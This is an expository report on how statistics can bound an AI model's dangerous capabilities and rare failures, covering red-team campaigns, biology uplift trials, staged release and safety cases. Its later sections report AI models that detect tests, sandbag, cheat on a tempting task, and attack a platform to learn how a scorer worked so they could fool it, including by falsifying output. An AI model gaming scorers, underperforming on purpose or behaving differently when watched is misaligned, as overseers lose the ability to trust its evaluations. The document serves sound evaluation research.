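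Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also propose a sequential test, in which testers check the evidence after every trial and stop once it is strong enough. Their method, the sequential probability ratio test, compares two possible success rates. With rates of 2% and 10%, testers start with a ratio of 1. They multiply it by 0.98/0.90, or about 1.089, after each trial without a success, and by 0.02/0.10, or 0.2, after each success. If the ratio reaches 20, they conclude that the rate is below the threshold. If it falls to 1/20, the model fails. The test then has at most a 5% chance of passing a model whose rate is 10%, and at most a 5% chance of failing one whose rate is 2%.

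A run with no successes ends after 36 trials, and each success adds about 20 more. Testing a model with a true rate of 2% takes about 56 trials on average, 37% fewer than the fixed 89. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report savings of up to 40% when the capability is truly absent. But about one run in eight would last longer than 89 trials, which makes it hard to book experts in advance. The method also saves nothing in a laboratory trial where everyone finishes at the same time.

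### Testing several capabilities at once

Suppose a model has ten dangerous capabilities, each exactly at its threshold, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly clearing one. If the tests are independent, the chance of wrongly clearing at least one is 40%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi give two corrections, one of which is the Bonferroni correction. It divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each test is allowed only a 0.5% chance of wrongly clearing a capability. If the threshold is a 10% success rate, a test that clears the model only if it has no successes then needs 51 trials instead of 29.

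The Simes correction is less strict. Testers rank the ten tests by p-value, which is the chance that a model exactly at the threshold would succeed no more often than the tested model did. They compare the smallest p-value with 0.5%, the next with 1%, and so on up to 5% for the largest. If any p-value is at or below its cutoff, testers can conclude that at least one of the ten capabilities is below its threshold, but they need a further procedure to say which.

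As with the two measures in bioequivalence, no correction is necessary if a model has to pass all ten tests before release. The regulator should insist on a correction if the developer can drop the safeguards for each capability whose test the model passes, because a single wrong result would then leave a dangerous capability without safeguards.

### Expert campaigns and positive controls

An expert attacking a model adapts each prompt to the last reply, so Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. To repeat it, testers have to start again with a different expert and no shared notes. Suppose five experts send 200 prompts each and none succeeds. Counting each prompt as a trial would give an upper bound of 0.3% on the success rate, but counting each campaign as a trial gives 45%.

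Five clean campaigns can still be strong evidence if the experts would almost certainly have succeeded against a capable model. Testers can check this with a positive control, a reference model known to have the capability. Let q₁ be the probability that a campaign succeeds against a capable model, and q₀ the probability that it appears to succeed against an acceptable one. After n campaigns without a success, the likelihood ratio is

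[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ

Kaur measures how well the procedure tells the two kinds of model apart in bits, where each bit halves the odds that the model is dangerous. These are some illustrative values for one campaign without a success:

| Success against a capable model (q₁) | Apparent success against an acceptable model (q₀) | Evidence | Effect on the odds of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 3.17 bits | Divided by 9 |
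| 90% | 85% | 0.58 bits | Divided by 1.5 |
| 90% | 90% | 0 bits | None |

A developer that published only its 90% success rate against capable models would hide the difference between these procedures. Kaur calculates that an ordinary set of prompts would need about 4,400 answers without a failure to match one campaign of the first kind, if a dangerous model fails once in 1,000 prompts and an acceptable one fails once in 2,000.

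Testers also have to estimate q₁ from a limited number of campaigns. If experts succeed in nine out of ten against the reference model, the true rate could be as low as 61% at 95% confidence. With q₀ at 10%, a clean campaign would then divide the odds by only 2.3 instead of 9. The estimate will also be too high if the new model deliberately underperforms when it detects a test and the reference model doesn't. If no model has yet shown the ability, testers have no true positive control and would have to rely on a related task.

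### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Some dangers depend on what a person can do with a model's help, so the unit of each trial has to be a person. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an industry report, describes tests in which novices work through part of a simulated threat with or without a model. The difference between the two groups' success rates is called uplift.

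In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues describe the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Over eight weeks, participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that used harmless materials and together resembled the process of making a virus. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and ran without the usual safety filters. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group had produced them.

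The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the models could have had any effect from cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to more than doubling it.

Other results favoured the AI group. More of its members succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), and its completion rate was higher on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. An analysis that pooled the tasks estimated a 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

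Hong and colleagues had expected many more people to finish, 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group. At those rates, 75 people per group would give 90% power. But only 6.6% of the internet group succeeded. At that rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would raise the rate to about 17%.

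Once the results are in, the upper confidence bound is more useful than the power. Because the AI group did slightly worse, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the increase is about 5.4 percentage points. In an article by one of the people who ran the trial, METR (2026) gives 15 points as an example of a larger effect that future trials might find. The bound is well below that, but an increase of 5.4 points would still mean about five more successes if 100 people attempted such work.

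The bound applies only to models from mid-2025 and to novices who had four hours of training with them. METR warns that such trials may understate what people can do in the real world, since many participants were slow to learn how to use the models. About 40% of the AI group never gave a model an image to analyse, although images can help explain why an experiment failed.

### How many people a trial needs

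The non-inferiority formula used to compare two AI models also works for two groups of people. Suppose that 6.6% of people succeed without a model and that the model makes no difference. To have an 80% chance of ruling out a given increase at 95% confidence, a trial needs these numbers:

| Increase to rule out, in percentage points | People per group |
|---|---|
| 10 | 77 |
| 5 | 306 |
| 2 | 1,907 |
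| 1 | 7,626 |

Hong and colleagues' trial was therefore about the right size to rule out a 10-point increase. Ruling out a 1-point increase would take about 15,000 people in total, 100 times as many as they recruited. Ruling out a 5-point increase takes 306 people per group if the model has no effect, but 964 if it raises success by 2 points. Ruling out a doubling of the success rate takes more people when the task is harder. If one unaided person in 1,000 succeeds, it takes about 12,400 people per group.

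The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to METR, which considers the need for skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money. Four new frontier models came out while it was running, and developers usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. METR therefore suggests running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the faster tests that developers run on each model. It considers this approach acceptable only if the developer can tighten safeguards after release, which isn't possible once anyone can download the model.

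Smaller trials can detect only very large effects. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists an earlier laboratory pilot with five people in each group. At that size, even three successes in one group and none in the other would not be statistically significant at the 5% level.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) later gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer, with no laboratory work. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). The contrast with Hong and colleagues' result suggests that the models of that time were much better at supplying knowledge than at making up for a lack of practical skill. A regulator could use a computer-based trial as an early warning,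 but novices' success in one doesn't show that they could do the physical work.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial that compared Beam with Kimi K3, a model that was already available. Novices wrote plans for a hypothetical biological task, and an expert scored each plan against a list of 14 elements. Such a trial can show only whether Beam adds to the danger from a model people already have. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

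### Presumed present or presumed absent

When a trial is inconclusive, approval depends on what the regulator presumes. If it presumes that the capability is absent, the developer can release the model unless the trial shows a significant increase in success. Hong and colleagues found no significant increase, so the models they tested would pass. If the regulator presumes that the capability is present, the developer has to show that the increase is smaller than a stated margin. The upper bound on the increase was 5.4 points, so the same models would pass with a margin of 10 points but fail with a margin of 5.

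The presumption matters more in smaller trials. Suppose a developer tests five people with a model and five without, and nobody succeeds. The model passes if the capability is presumed absent, but fails with any sensible margin if it is presumed present, because the increase in the success rate could still be as large as 35 percentage points. Presuming presence therefore gives developers a reason to run larger trials, as the bioequivalence rules do for drug companies.

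Presuming that a model has a dangerous capability also has drawbacks. A developer with a weak and harmless model can't reasonably spend $1.9 million proving it. Restrictions on biology questions also hinder scientists who have good reasons for asking, and if the margin is very small, no affordable trial could justify lifting those restrictions.

The presumption should therefore depend on how close the model is to the threshold. *Safety Cases* (2024) argues that tests for dangerous capabilities are conservative only when they leave a large margin of safety, since later tools could make a model more capable. The UK AI Security Institute says that confidence in an argument based on such tests should fall as results approach the threshold. The regulator could presume, without a human trial, that a model lacks the capability if it consistently scores below a model already judged safe on the relevant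 benchmarks. This option is no longer available for frontier models in biology, where METR says they now beat experts on most benchmarks. For those models, the regulator should presume that the capability is present unless the developer proves otherwise.

### Anthropic's biology thresholds in autumn 2026

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, and in practice the burden of proof for one is the opposite of that for the other. A model meets the lower threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain known weapons and use them, with the potential for catastrophic damage. In its September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic said it was hard to be fully confident whether the model met this threshold, and treated it as if it did. The safeguards for this threshold include filters that check requests in real time, limits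 on who can bypass them, and security against theft of the model.

Anthropic can accept this presumption fairly easily because it can sell the same model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable, the version with strong biology safeguards, is available to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical work can apply for Mythos. For a developer that publishes its models for download, the same presumption could prevent release altogether.

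A model meets the higher threshold if it can replace the scarce expertise needed to develop new weapons. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 did not meet it, citing the model's poor strategic judgement, its lack of new ideas and mistakes that only experts would catch. The expert panels behind these findings were small. Of three chemistry experts, two rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and the third gave it the lowest possible score. None gave it the top score. Even if the three were a random sample of qualified chemists, this result would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with up to 63% of such chemists giving it the top score.

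Another exercise suggested that Mythos 5.1 was close to the threshold. Generalist biologists, working with experts in using AI, planned a defence against an engineered crop disease, and graders couldn't reliably tell their plans from those of plant disease specialists. Anthropic had already called its decision on the earlier Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It gave Mythos 5.1 the same expanded biology safeguards as Mythos 5, although it had concluded that the new model was below the higher threshold. This was sensible, because that conclusion rested on the opinions of a few people.

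Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2 in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but asked what score would have changed it. In the exercise Mowshowitz quotes, no team's report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, but in 27 of 32 responses, participants said the task would have been impossible in the time allowed without the model. Mowshowitz also doubted that this method would detect a sudden jump in ability in advance. A regulator can't remove that doubt by setting a number, but it can require developers to state before testing which results they would treat as crossing the threshold.

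## Failures too rare to bound by testing before release

If a regulator applied aviation's one-in-a-billion limit to each request sent to an AI model, the developer would need about 3 billion clean runs at 95% confidence, a figure that Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, calculate for software in general. At 99% confidence, it would need 4.6 billion. Levy and Perl suggest using Hoeffding's inequality to find the sample size for this limit at 99% confidence. Even with no failures, that gives

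n = ln(100) / (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸

or about 500 million times as many trials as the exact method. At a billion trials a second, they would take 73 years.

If each answer takes ten seconds, 10,000 copies of a model could generate 3 billion answers in about five weeks. Writing 3 billion independent prompts is much harder. If results from the same template have a correlation of 0.1, testers need at least 300 million templates, however many variants they make of each. They also need a judge that can recognise every kind of failure.

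### The 1993 results on critical software

Two papers from 1993 explain why testing can't establish such limits for software that controls aircraft or reactors. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. It would fail about once every 10 billion hours, so testers would wait more than a million years on average to see a failure with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

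Butler and Finelli then examined two possible shortcuts. The first is to fix each bug as it appears, plot the failure rate after each fix, and extend the line. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would be reliable enough after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

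The other shortcut is redundancy. If three separately written programs each fail once in a million inputs, and fail independently, a system that follows the majority should fail only about three times in a trillion inputs. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict.

An AI developer makes the same assumption if it multiplies the failure rates of a model and a filter. Suppose the model answers one risky request in 1,000 harmfully, and the filter misses one harmful answer in 1,000. The product is one in a million. But if the disguises that fool the model also fool the filter 10% of the time, the combined rate is one in 10,000. To show that the filter misses no more than one in 1,000 of the harmful answers this model really gives, testers need about 3,000 of those answers.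 Collecting them would take about 3 million requests, the same number needed to test the whole system directly for a limit of one in a million.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but run quickly in tests. If a system handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time before a failure falls to 16 days. Popular AI models receive inputs far more often; Angell and colleagues note that people send language models billions of queries a day.

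The second paper, by Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, treats the problem with Bayesian statistics. If software has run for t hours without failing, and an observer has no other information about it, the chance that it will run for another s hours without failing is

t / (t + s)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 without one is 50%, and the chance of another million is about 0.1%. Earlier successes by the same developer don't add much confidence either. If its first ten products all met an ultra-high standard, a similar calculation gives an 11-in-12 chance that the next one will.

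Littlewood and Strigini report that aviation's guidelines for certifying software set no numerical limit on software errors, because no available method could verify one with enough confidence. The guidelines relied on good development practice instead. British nuclear guidelines did not let operators assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so operators needed separate safety systems as well. About 30,000 tests without a failure can support that figure at 95% confidence. An AI regulator could likewise refuse to credit any safeguard with a lower failure rate than tests have shown.

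### What 270 million driverless miles show

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure formula to driverless cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show at 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. With 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, this would take 12.5 years. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Showing a 20% improvement on human drivers would take 5 billion miles, according to *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020).

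A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion, objects that this approach ignores everything about a car except its mileage. Any company building one would take precautions that justify some confidence before the car is driven, so the contributor prefers to calculate how much the driving adds to that confidence. This is more realistic, but it may not reduce the required mileage by much. Littlewood and Strigini show that someone who tests software for 1,000 hours can conclude that it will probably run for a million only if they more or less believed that already.

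The driverless taxi company Waymo has now covered almost the distance in Kalra and Paddock's estimate. Waymo reports more than 270 million miles in five metropolitan areas through June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. It also reports 95% fewer crashes that cause serious injury or death, a reduction of 55, which implies about 58 such crashes for human drivers and three for Waymo. At 95% confidence, three crashes are compatible with a true average of up to 7.8, so Waymo's rate is at most about 13% of the human rate if the human estimate is accurate. This is strong evidence that its cars are much safer than human drivers on the roads they use.

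The evidence on deaths alone is weaker. At the 2013 national rate, about three people would die over 271 million miles. Even no deaths over that distance would fall just short of showing, at 95% confidence, that Waymo's death rate is below the national rate. A single death would raise the distance needed to 435 million miles. The large reduction in serious crashes makes a lower death rate likely, but Waymo hasn't yet driven enough miles to show it from deaths alone.

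The result also depends on where the cars drive. They use only urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). An independent study of about 50 million earlier miles, reported in Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), found that the cars had fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers overall but a higher rate in Austin. A system can therefore perform well on average but worse in a particular place or type of use.

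### How drug makers show sterility

Makers of injections and other sterile drugs have the same problem. The usual standard is that no more than one unit in a million may contain a living microbe. A sterility test of 20 units can't show this, because 20 clean units rule out only contamination rates above about 14%. A batch with 1% of its units contaminated would pass 82% of the time.

Manufacturers therefore validate the sterilising process. They measure how quickly it kills hardy microbes while enough survive to be counted, then run it long enough to reach the target. Suppose each minute of heat kills 90% of the microbes and a unit starts with 100. After two minutes, an average of one microbe per unit survives. After eight minutes, the average is one per million units. The manufacturer then checks that each batch received enough heat for enough time, which is far easier than searching for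 one contaminated unit in a million.

The calculation works because heat kills microbes at a steady rate that manufacturers can measure. Nobody has found a similar law for language models. If one round of safety training cuts harmful answers by 90%, a developer can't assume that two more rounds will bring the total reduction to 99.9%. Engineers can also protect a physical part by building it to withstand more stress than it will meet. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this is rarely possible with software, because software fails on particular combinations of events rather than when some identifiable stress gets too high.

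### Statistical methods that reach rarer failures

Testers can get more information from each trial by concentrating on the inputs or answers where failures are most likely, but this requires assumptions that ordinary random testing doesn't.

Ray and Thakkar combine testing with mathematical proof. Their tool first proves how a program behaves on as many inputs as possible, then tests only the rest. If the proof rules out failures on all but one in 1,000 of the inputs users will send, the 3 billion runs fall to 3 million. If it leaves one in a million unproven, 3,000 runs are enough. The calculation assumes testers know exactly how often each input will occur, and the tool handles only fairly simple programs that work with whole numbers. Levy and Perl report that exact proofs become impractical for neural networks with more than a few thousand neurons, which rules out frontier models. The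 approach might still suit ordinary software around a model, such as a rule that limits how much money an AI agent can transfer.

For language models, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, which draws answers from a version of the model that fails more often. They create this unsafe version by altering the model's internal activations so that it refuses less. They then weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to give it:

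estimated failure rate = average of [H × P(answer from original) / P(answer from unsafe version)]

where H is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a safe one. If the original gives a certain harmful answer once in a million attempts and the unsafe version gives it once in 100, each appearance counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure.

Angell and colleagues tested the method on the same 313 requests and five models as in their repeated-sampling experiment. Its estimates from 1,000 answers per request generally agreed with estimates from 10,000 ordinary answers. Across their experiments, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples and could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. At that rate, 500 ordinary answers would contain no failures about 95% of the time.

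However, the comparison left out requests for which none of the 10,000 ordinary answers was harmful, so it supports the method only at rates that ordinary sampling can detect. For much rarer failures, testers have to assume that the unsafe version fails in the same ways as the original. If the original sometimes gives a kind of harmful answer that the unsafe version rarely gives, a small sample from the unsafe version will usually miss it and the estimate will be too low, so a regulator should not treat the estimate as an upper confidence bound. Testers also need access to the model's weights, a reliable judge and a list of requests to try.

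The list matters because small changes in wording can greatly change the failure rate. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective as attacks. Rewording one request raised the estimated failure rate of the model Phi-4 from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. A very low estimate for one wording therefore gives little reassurance about other wordings.

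Testers can also extrapolate from the highest failure rates they have seen. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a failure rate of 1 in a million, the riskiest of 1,000 has a rate of 1 in 100,000, and the riskiest of 10,000 has a rate of 1 in 10,000. If the pattern continues, the riskiest of a million prompts will have a rate of about 1 in 100. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, provides formal ways to fit and extend such patterns.

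Angell and colleagues tried a forecast of this kind on their 7,725 reworded requests. They used the estimates for 30% of the requests to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, and the predictions were reliable. But the second group was only about twice as large as the first, and a random split would usually put versions of the same request in both. A forecast for a public release would have to extend to millions of new requests. It would also assume that those requests come from the same population as the test prompts, which would stop being true once attackers found and shared a new trick.

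Nazeri and colleagues use a different method, which can prove a minimum failure rate for a model. For a fixed prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible answer. Their program searches for harmful answers and adds up their probabilities. The total can't exceed the true failure rate, because any harmful answers the program missed would only raise the total. In one test on a small Llama model, ordinary sampling found no failures and gave an interval of 0 to 4.9% for the failure rate. With the same amount of computing, the search proved that the rate was at least 6 in 10 million.

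This is enough to fail the model under a limit of 1 in 10 million for that prompt, but no result of this kind could show that a model passes. A proven upper bound would require the program to account for nearly all possible answers, and there are far too many. The proof also relies on the judge, which in this test counted any answer containing one of three listed terms as harmful, whether or not it would have helped anyone.

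These methods are most useful for finding problems before release. A high estimate of the failure rate, or a proven lower bound on it, gives a regulator good reason to refuse approval, but a low estimate depends on assumptions that nobody can check when failures are this rare.

### What drug trials leave for after approval

Drug regulators approve medicines knowing that some side effects are too rare to have appeared in trials. ICH E1, an international guideline, covers drugs for long-term use against conditions that aren't life-threatening. It calls for about 1,500 people in total to have taken a new drug before approval, including 300 to 600 who took it for six months and 100 who took it for a year. If none of the 1,500 has a particular side effect, the upper bound on its rate is about 0.2% at 95% confidence. For a year of use, the bound is about 3%, because only 100 people took the drug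 that long.

A drug side effect that occurs in one person in 10,000 has an 86% chance of not appearing in a trial of 1,500 people. If a million people then took the drug, about 100 would have the side effect. A side effect that takes two years to develop can't appear in a one-year trial of any size.

Regulators therefore keep collecting reports after approval, and can restrict or withdraw a drug. Reports can arrive quickly, as the 9,000 about the new version of Lévothyrox did. But they don't give a failure rate by themselves, because some patients don't report their symptoms and others report symptoms the drug didn't cause.

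### A release in three stages

An AI regulator could use a staged release to collect evidence after approval. The developer first offers the model to a limited number of users, then expands access if few enough failures occur. As with the switching rules in factory inspection, a good record leads to looser restrictions. Kalra and Paddock similarly call for rules on driverless cars designed to change as the technology and the evidence develop.

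As an invented example, suppose an AI agent pays refunds to customers, and a failure is a payment to the wrong person, which costs $1,000 on average. Before release, the agent completes 30,000 simulated refunds without a failure, so the upper bound on its failure rate is 1 in 10,000. The regulator then allows three stages of 30 days each:

| Stage | Refunds | Upper bound at the start | Expected failures at that bound | Expected cost | Upper bound after a clean stage |
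|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 30 | $30,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 3 million | 1 in 100,000 | 30 | $30,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 3 | 30 million | 1 in 1,000,000 | 30 | $30,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 |

The expected failures and costs assume that the agent fails at the upper bound rate and that nobody stops it. Each stage is ten times as large as the last, but its upper bound is ten times lower, so the expected cost stays the same. If the developer had released the agent for all 33.3 million refunds after the simulated test, the same calculation would give 3,330 failures and a cost of $3.3 million.

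A stopping rule reduces the harm further. Suppose the developer must pause the agent after the first failure and takes a day to notice it. At the rates in the table, the agent fails about once a day, so the expected number of failures in a stage is about two instead of 30, or about eight if the developer takes a week to notice. The regulator should therefore limit the time taken to detect failures as well as the number of refunds.

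Ending the release after one failure would reject some good agents. An agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 100 million has a 26% chance of at least one failure in stage 3. The regulator could instead require a pause and an investigation after each of the first two failures, and end the stage only after a third. Stage 3 would then need about 63 million refunds to support the same upper bound, but this agent would fail it less than 3% of the time.

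A developer that changes the agent after a failure can't rely fully on the earlier record. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that only a long period without failures seems able to show that it didn't. The changed agent should therefore repeat the simulated refunds and stage 1, unless the developer can show that the change affects nothing else.

The bounds in the table also assume that monitoring catches every failure. If it catches half of them, a stage 1 with no detected failures supports a limit of only 1 in 50,000. The developer can estimate the detection rate by planting false payments and counting how many the monitoring finds. The developer also needs enough staff to check the alerts. In stage 3, the agent handles a million refunds a day, so a monitor that wrongly flags one in 1,000 would produce 1,000 false alerts daily.

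Early users need to resemble later ones too. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same software can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that they knew of no way to convert a result from one site to another. A developer that starts with enthusiastic volunteers may learn little about how the agent will perform for everyone else. The developer would do better to choose the first customers at random from those who will eventually use the agent, and to include many companies so that the refunds are close to independent.

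### Harms that a staged release can't measure

A staged release suits refund errors because the company can see each one and repay the customer. If a single failure could kill thousands of people, pausing the release after the first one would be too late. A stage without failures would also add very little evidence about such a rare event. If a model had a 1-in-1,000 chance each month of contributing to a deadly attack, it would get through a three-month release without such an attack 99.7% of the time.

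Misuse can also go undetected. A person who gets help with a weapon has strong reasons to hide it, and any attack may come months later with no visible link to the model. A release stage with no known misuse may therefore still have had some. Attackers may also be missing from the early stages, especially if the developer checks users' identities.

A developer who counts the dangerous answers a filter blocks still doesn't know how many the filter missed. People could read a random sample of conversations to look for these, but if they read 10,000 out of a million, they have only a 1% chance of seeing any particular missed answer.

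Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't pause the model, count its uses or recall the copies. The developer could run all three stages on its own servers before publishing the weights, but the results would apply to the original model with the developer's safeguards in place. Other people can modify the published model and remove those safeguards, so a record of no failures on the developer's servers gives no upper bound on the failure rate of the modified copies.

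## How test results fit into a safety case

A test result applies directly only to the version of the model that testers ran, under the conditions they chose. To conclude that a release is safe enough, the developer also has to argue in the safety case that real use will resemble the test in the ways that matter.

### What a confidence level leaves out

A 95% confidence level accounts only for the role of chance in which inputs were sampled. Kaur writes that relying on a test also requires that its inputs represent real use and that the model's good behaviour extend beyond the particular prompts tested.

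Untested uses can matter more than sampling error. Suppose the upper bound on the failure rate in testing is 1%, but 5% of real requests are of a kind the testers never tried, such as very long conversations. The test puts no limit on failures in that 5%, so the overall rate could be as high as 6%. Testing ten times as many prompts of the kinds already tried would lower that upper bound only to about 5.1%.

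Attackers can also make a result out of date. If someone finds a trick that works half the time, and 2% of risky requests come to use it, the failure rate rises by about one percentage point, which is enough on its own to reach a limit of 1 in 100.

The product may change too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published with the model, found that the model handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where it receives extra safety instructions. A business that uses the model without those instructions can't rely on the better result. If a developer later gives a model new tools, such as the ability to run programs, each failure may do more harm.

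A model may also undermine a test by behaving differently when it detects that it is being tested, or by deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging.

### How often models notice a test

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured whether 12 models could tell tests from real use. They collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, showed them to each model, and asked up to five questions about where each record came from. A record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. A randomly chosen test record outscored a randomly chosen real one about 76% of the time for the weakest models and about 89% of the time for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest. Guessing would give 50%. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

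These figures show what models can do when asked directly, but not how often they think about tests unprompted or whether they act on the thought. The real records came from public sources, which may differ from a developer's actual traffic. A model could also hide its ability by answering dishonestly.

Counting how often a model mentions a test is less reliable, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. According to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, the model did better than its predecessor on Anthropic's measure of spoken test awareness, but other analysis suggested that it could often tell tests from real use anyway. Anthropic called the rates of test awareness in Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, "significant, and not always verbalized".

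Anthropic therefore also examines models' internal activity. An investigator uses tools for reading that activity to review each record from an automated behaviour test, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a concrete choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of records, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. The criticism in the title is fair, because Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much awareness of being tested changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction, so a reader can't use the 43% to correct a failure rate.

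A small outside experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can change its behaviour substantially. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a task designed to tempt it to do so. The rate fell to 7% when an opening line identified the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and covered one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 may also have recognised the task as a test without the line, so the gap between tests and real use could be larger.

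If a model gave harmful answers five times as often in real use as in tests, 299 test prompts with no harmful answers would support an upper limit of about 1 harmful answer in 20 in real use, instead of 1 in 100. A regulator could ask developers to run matched tests, with and without signs that the model is being tested, and publish the difference in how often it gives harmful answers.

Some test results should be discarded. Anthropic didn't publish full results from one set of tests of Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often recognised the scenarios, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2025). The set consisted of many variants of three basic scenarios, so a model that recognised one would probably recognise them all.

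### Underperformance and attempts to learn the scoring

A model that hides an ability can undermine several kinds of evidence at once. If it makes a single decision about how to behave whenever it infers that it is being tested, every result depends on that decision. Kaur shows that all the sources together then can't provide more information than the decision does. Suppose a dangerous model has a 5% chance of recognising the whole programme of tests and hiding its ability throughout. Clean results then reduce the odds of danger by a factor of at most 20, even if the developer adds expert attacks and human trials to its automated tests.

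Anthropic reported that monitoring of Mythos 5.1 inside the company found no sandbagging. Anthropic also found the model among the most capable it had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing side tasks undetected, which it called weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. The sandbagging result is reassuring only if the monitoring would have detected sandbagging. Testers could check this by training a model to underperform and seeing whether the monitoring detects it.

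Agents may also try to learn how a test is scored. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined an incident in July in which about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Many of the agents had impossible tasks because of faults in the test. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it, rather than to steal the answers. Roughly 7% of the records METR evaluated contained some falsified output, all on a small scale.

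Greenblatt (2026), who took part in the investigation, writes in a summary that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. The investigators had about 1,300 records, lacked data on some activity, and relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents for the analysis. Even so, the incident shows that a high score may reflect a weakness in the scorer. If agents can alter the records, reviewing them later may not reveal the problem.

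### How doubt about assumptions caps the conclusion

Suppose a test supports a claim at 95% confidence, and the regulator thinks there is an 80% chance that the test's assumptions hold. To combine the two figures, the regulator has to treat both as degrees of belief, and treating the 95% that way requires a prior. For example, if every failure rate from 0% to 100% seemed equally likely before the test, 299 prompts without a failure would give a 95% probability that the rate is below 1 in 100.

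The overall belief in the claim is then

a × c + (1 − a) × b

where a is the probability that the assumptions hold, c is the probability of the claim if they do, and b is its probability if they don't. With a at 80% and c at 95%, the first term is 76%. The second can add anything from nothing to 20 points, because a model may be safe even if the test was worthless. A regulator who gives no credit for that possibility has 76% confidence in the claim.

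Testing more prompts can raise c but not the probability that the assumptions hold. With that probability at 80%, the evidence would support no more than 80% even if c reached 100%. Raising it to 90% does more, since the same 299 prompts would then support 85.5%. To reach 95% overall on this basis, the regulator must be more than 95% sure of the assumptions, because sampling error lowers the overall figure further.

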